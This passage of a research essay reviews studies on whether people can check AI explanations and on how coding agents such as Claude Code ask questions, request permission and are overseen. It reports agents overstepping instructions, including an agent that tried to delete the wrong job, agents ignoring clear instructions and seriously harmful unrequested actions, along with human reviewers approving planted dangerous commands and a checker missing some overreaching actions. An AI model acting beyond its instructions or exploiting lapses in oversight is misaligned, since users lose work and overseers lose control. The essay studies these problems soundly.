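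Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. For example, one program listed the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition would sometimes have required repeats, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

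Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the postcondition's requirements, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation, and more confident (4.25 out of 5) than with no explanation (3.99). The restated question could likewise leave out the problem with the second server while making Marta feel that she understands the choice.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The programmers also had to judge whether a statement was true, while Marta has to say which consequence she prefers. So the experiment suggests that she couldn't check the agent's description, but not that she would answer the restated question badly if the description were right.

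### Trusting the explanation

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn from experience how far to trust an AI's explanations, but only if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. Students adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been right in none.

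The students didn't find true answers more convincing than false ones. In the final conversation, the model persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also couldn't tell why a model was unreliable. When it had been wrong every time, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

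When people didn't learn the correct answers, a model's good record no longer made them more likely to side with it. Jones and colleagues report that people sided with a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and with a consistently right one 38% of the time. Marta's situation is closer to this one, because she may not learn anything about her website's design until a server fails, perhaps years later.

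These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the last question in the first experiment was one the student had been especially unsure about, and the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible. But the results suggest that Marta can't judge the agent's explanation by how convincing it sounds.

She could look for evidence outside her conversation with the AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes checks made within that conversation from those that use an independent point of comparison. Asking the same AI to explain itself is useful, but it is a check of the first kind.

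Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help on the sentences that their AI checker was unsure about. Individuals working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's web searches and the passages it had quoted raised this to 73.3%. People who read the passages weren't shown the AI's verdict, and when that verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help.

When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. This suggests showing the principal the underlying evidence before the agent's conclusion, or instead of it. For Marta, that evidence might be the hosting company's own description of what happens when the second server fails.

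Independent evidence can only help people who read it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users and AI-generated legal advice, concludes that people usually act on the advice without anyone verifying it. Independent evidence may therefore help less in everyday use than in an experiment that pays people to look at it.

### Splitting the question

Another remedy is to replace the hard question with several easy ones. Marta can say how many orders she gets in an hour, whether customers pay in advance, and whether she would notice if an order went missing. The agent can then work out which design fits her answers.

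In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had suggested. For checking a translation of "I could do nothing but cry", for example, the list included questions about what two Lojban words meant.

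The smaller questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. People in both groups became more confident in its answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of the smaller questions it listed was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, although often fewer than half were. People may have spent their time on the less useful questions. They had also read GPT-4's answer before they started, which could have influenced what they looked for.

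Splitting a problem into smaller questions should work better for Marta, because hers are about her own bakery and need no research. The smaller Lojban questions were often still difficult for people who couldn't solve the whole problem. But even if Marta answers every question perfectly, she has to trust the agent to ask the right ones and combine her answers correctly. If it never asks about weddings, it may treat a lost wedding order as no more serious than a lost order for a box of biscuits.

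### Having models argue both sides

Debate is meant to reduce the need for that trust. One model would argue for design A and another for design B, and each would have a reason to point out what the other had left out. Marta might then hear about the problem with the second server from the model arguing for A.

Newer studies have tested debate without hiding a text from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question a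 language model about law, medicine or Lojban, after showing half of them the model's arguments for both answers.

The table shows how often people were right. Where there is an arrow, the first figure is their accuracy beforehand.

| Study | Questions about | One adviser | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
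| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine, Lojban | 69% | 73% |

In the first three studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. This makes debate look better than it would in a comparison with an ordinary assistant, which normally gives the answer it considers most likely. In the COVID-19 study, people who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for a wrong one.

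Recchia and colleagues used an adviser that wasn't assigned a side and was right 75% of the time when asked directly. With this adviser, showing people both arguments didn't significantly change their overall accuracy, although it did help when the model's own answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues also found no gain from showing people two opposing cases, which did significantly worse than showing them evidence alone. Debate therefore seems to protect people from a bad adviser more than it improves on a good one. That could still be valuable to Marta, who can't tell whether her adviser is good or bad.

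Her answer might not be accurate enough to use, however. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement, but 57.6% is fairly close to a coin flip, and an agent that was 70% sure of design A should ignore an answer with that accuracy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which is also too low. Among people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right. An answer that accurate could change the agent's choice, but accuracy would need to reach 80% to make asking worthwhile.

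These questions were deliberately obscure, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The judges in the story experiment did much better, perhaps because they had genuine quotes to rely on. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 research comparing four kinds of oversight, including debate. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using such methods in production.

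### Teaching the principal first

The agent could also explain replication to Marta before asking her to choose. Suppose this lesson would raise her accuracy from 60% to 90%. Asking would then be worth 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 7 for guessing, so the lesson is worthwhile only if its burden on her is less than 1. If the right design were worth 1,000 instead of 10, asking after the lesson would be worth 899 and guessing 700, so the burden could be up to 199. Teaching makes sense for a hospital choosing a records system, but probably not for a bakery's website.

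There is little direct evidence on how much a lesson would help. In Jain and colleagues' first round of fact-checking, people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, people from the same pool, who by then had practiced more, were right 82.7% of the time. Practice is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the researchers didn't compare randomly chosen groups with and without it.

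Showing the more experienced group the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than people working alone. An agent that kept giving Marta the same explanations after she had learned the basics could therefore make her judgments less accurate.

Reading a single debate doesn't seem to teach people much. Carro and colleagues tested whether it helped people answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it, but the second figure was not significantly better than chance.

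If the agent gives Marta the lesson, she will use it to check what the agent tells her later, so a mistake in the lesson could hide other mistakes. A textbook or a friend who builds websites would give her an independent check but take more of her time.

### Ignorance of means and authority over ends

In all of these experiments, the right answer didn't depend on who was judging. A translation into Lojban is correct or incorrect whatever the reader wants. Marta's choice of design depends partly on facts like this, including how often servers fail and how long copying takes, and she is a poor person to ask about them. But the choice also depends on how much she minds losing an order compared with making customers wait, and an engineer can't answer that for her.

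Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. This claim does not come from their experiments, and it is slightly overstated. Marta decides what her bakery should aim for, but her answer to a particular question may still be unreliable because the wording can influence it.

An agent can use this distinction by asking about ends and working out the means itself. Suppose it estimates that design A would lose two orders a year and that design B would cost €200 more a year. Ignoring the slight delay, B is better if avoiding a lost order is worth more than €100 to Marta. The agent can ask, "Would you pay €100 to avoid losing a customer's order?" Marta has never heard of replication, but she can imagine a wedding without a cake, so she says yes and the agent chooses B.

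The agent's estimates still have to be right. If design A would really lose only one order every five years, B would cost €1,000 for each order saved, and Marta's honest answer would lead to the wrong design. Asking her again wouldn't reveal the mistake, but an engineer could find it without knowing what she wants. So when the stakes are high enough, the principal can say what she wants while someone else checks the agent's plan for achieving it.

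Means and ends are not always easy to separate, because Marta may care about some of the means for their own sake. For example, she may want her customers' addresses to stay in her own country, or refuse to use a particular hosting company. An agent that treats the server's location as a technical detail will never ask her where it should be.

She may also want something different once she knows what is possible. If the site could detect a lost order and email the customer within a minute, losing one would be a nuisance instead of a disaster, and she might no longer pay €100 to prevent it. She can't ask for this feature if she doesn't know it exists, so the agent has to mention it before her answer about lost orders is much use.

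If Marta replies, "I don't know, you choose," she has told the agent nothing about which design suits her, so its confidence in A should stay at 70%. But she has given it permission to decide, and she has the right to do that even though she doesn't understand the designs.

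## Records from deployed AI agents

Companies that run AI agents keep records of the agents' work, including when an agent stops to ask a question. Most of these records come from people doing their own work rather than a task a researcher gave them. Much of the public evidence concerns coding agents, which write programs, edit files and run commands on a user's computer.

### How often agents ask

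Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study divides each session into turns, which start when Claude Code begins working and end when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did.

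Anthropic gives the rates only in a chart. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by a software company, puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

An agent that followed the value-of-information calculation would also ask more on complex tasks, because they leave more decisions open and a wrong guess wastes more work. But the rates don't show whether Claude Code asked good questions. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features may affect the rates.

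*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to publish, found much lower rates. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users objected to its work far more often, after about 46% of their prompts, usually once it had finished.

The 16.4% and 3% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first covers only the most complex tasks and the second covers all tasks. The users also differed, since open-source developers who let strangers read their sessions are an unusual group. Both studies used language models to label the sessions. Anthropic has many more sessions, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading them to check the labels. Outsiders can check the SWE-chat labels by reading the sessions.

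Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked clarifying questions about as often when it wrote nearly all of the final code as when it wrote none of it. An agent that writes everything makes more choices on the user's behalf, so it arguably should ask more, but people who delegate everything may care less about the details.

### What the questions are about

Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping into groups. The table lists the commonest reasons on each side.

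| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
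| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of Claude Code's stops (35% plus 13%) were clarifying questions in the sense used here, meant to find out what the user wanted. Another third were requests for things like test results and passwords. Users can answer these more reliably, since a password doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

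Questions that ask the user to choose between approaches are more prone to the problems described in earlier sections. The agent writes the options and decides which comes first, and the user may understand them no better than Marta understood replication. Anthropic counted these questions but didn't assess the answers.

Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements, which suggests that most coding goals are fairly stable. The SWE-chat labels also suggest this. The user is labeled a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Each session got only one such label, so the true share of sessions with a change of mind is probably higher.

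*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person and coding agents tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. The agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current result. But every large improvement came after the person sent the agent to look at a different part of the system or refused to believe it had reached a limit, and none came after the person supplied information the agent lacked.

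Someone less demanding might have accepted one of those 24 offers to stop and ended up with slower programs. The offers look a little like the steering in the formal models, but the evidence is weak because offering to stop is often sensible, and a single project can't show why the agent did it so often.

### Misunderstandings that surfaced later

Zhang and colleagues, who built Drift-Bench++, also looked for misunderstandings in 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Two language models judged whether the user's later messages corrected, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which both judges agreed, 23.7% showed some misaligned intent.

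This rate doesn't cover everything people asked the agent to do. The judges may have agreed more often on clear cases, and the researchers included only sessions with at least two user messages, because a correction has to follow an earlier request. That excluded people who got what they wanted from one message and people who gave up after one bad result. The judges also looked for changes of goal, not only misunderstandings, and a question at the start can't reveal a later change.

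The misaligned sessions had more tool calls (actions such as running a command or opening a web page) and lower quality scores. Misunderstandings may have caused both differences, but difficult tasks could have caused the misunderstandings, the extra calls and the lower scores. Company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the sessions, so nobody else can check the labels.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined the causes of such failures in 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important. For example, one agent had to divide a long list into pages. It built a list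 that kept loading as the user scrolled, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. Asking which of the two the developer wanted would probably have prevented the mistake.

Clarifying questions would have helped less with the most common failure, in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. This happened in 38% of the episodes, and the agent had usually received the instruction clearly. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. Tang and colleagues attribute 15% of the episodes to underspecified instructions and 36% to a failure to follow clear ones. They couldn't determine the cause of another 27%.

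The labels for causes are fairly rough, since the language model that assigned them matched human experts only 72% of the time. The count also leaves out developers who fixed the code themselves without objecting. Even so, the results suggest that better questions would address only a minority of the complaints developers make about coding agents.

Correcting an agent afterwards is often easy. In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. When a wrong guess does so little harm, letting the agent guess can be better than answering its questions. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and in the episodes where the conversation showed a fix, the agent corrected itself without a complaint from the developer only 3% of the time.

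### Permission prompts and plans

Coding agents also ask users for permission to carry out particular actions, such as running a command. These permission prompts aren't clarifying questions, because the agent has already decided what it thinks the user wants.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A clarifying question would have been "Which job do you mean?" A permission prompt would have shown the user a deletion command to allow or refuse. The user could have caught the mistake by reading the job's name carefully, but refusing the command wouldn't have told the agent which job to cancel.

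Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands users should have refused.

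Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

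The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers rather than following the same people as they tired. Testers who approved everything quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would produce some of the fall even without fatigue.

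Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. In an earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic reported that the checker had missed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrote that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The later test suggests that few people review that carefully.

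A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off, which suggests that many users find the prompts tiresome. The value-of-information formula treats the burden of asking a clarifying question as a fixed amount, c, but a question can also make people less attentive to the next one. An agent that asks about trivial details may therefore get a careless answer when it asks about something important.

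Claude Code can also present a plan and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is closer to a clarifying question than a permission prompt is, because it lets users compare the agent's understanding of the task with their own. It also comes before the work, when changing direction takes little effort, and one plan can cover many commands.

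The contrast suggests that people give more thought to occasional questions about the direction of the work than to constant questions about single steps. But Claude Code's plans may also be wrong more often than its commands, and rejecting a plan may be the easiest way to ask for a small change. Planting flawed plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, would show how carefully people read them. People who consider a question carefully may still fail to check the work carefully later, as the smart lock experiment found.

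In auto mode, the checker reviews commands so the user doesn't have to. When it blocks one, Claude Code usually finds a safer method or asks the user. Reviewing fewer commands could leave users with more attention for questions about what they want, although Anthropic's figures don't show whether they answer those questions more carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier projects, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes were equally safe. The test with paid testers avoids this problem because people and the checker judged the same commands.

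### What users bring to the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who succeeds with Claude Code, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, so people already divide the work roughly as Marta and her agent should.

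Claude rated each user's expertise at the particular task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can still count as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules her program must enforce. By this standard, Marta might be an expert on cake orders and a novice on servers.

Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. A "verified" success required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The researchers compared sessions that matched in kind, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group.

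| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users; experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

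These results fit the idea that an agent benefits from a principal who understands the problem, even one who doesn't understand the code. They are only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because Anthropic didn't separately examine how users answered such questions. Experts may do better because they write clearer initial instructions or notice mistakes sooner.

The ratings may also exaggerate the link between expertise and success. Claude judged both from the same conversation, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A confused session could therefore lower both ratings. Experts may also be more likely to ask for tests, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. This second problem affects the partial success figures less, because they didn't require firm evidence, and novices did worse on that measure too.

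If knowledge causes the difference, teaching novices the basics could help them a great deal, while further lessons would add little. But we can't tell from these records whether knowledge is the cause, since nobody randomly chose which users got lessons. People who know their subject may also be more persistent or have better-organised projects.

### Whether users were glad later

None of these records shows what users would have endorsed later. Suppose Claude Code offers a developer two designs, and she picks the first because it is listed first. The program passes its tests and she saves it. The log will show a question, an answer and a verified success, even if six months later she wishes she had chosen the other design.

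The closest evidence of what users later thought of an agent's code is how much of it they kept. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept about 59% of agent-written code in the versions they saved. The share was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. This could mean that the agent understood those users better, but Baumann and colleagues point out that the users may have checked less. A static-analysis program, which looks for security flaws without running the code, also found about three times as many new flaws per line in those sessions as in sessions where people and agents wrote the code together. Users therefore probably kept some code that they would have rejected if they had examined it more closely.
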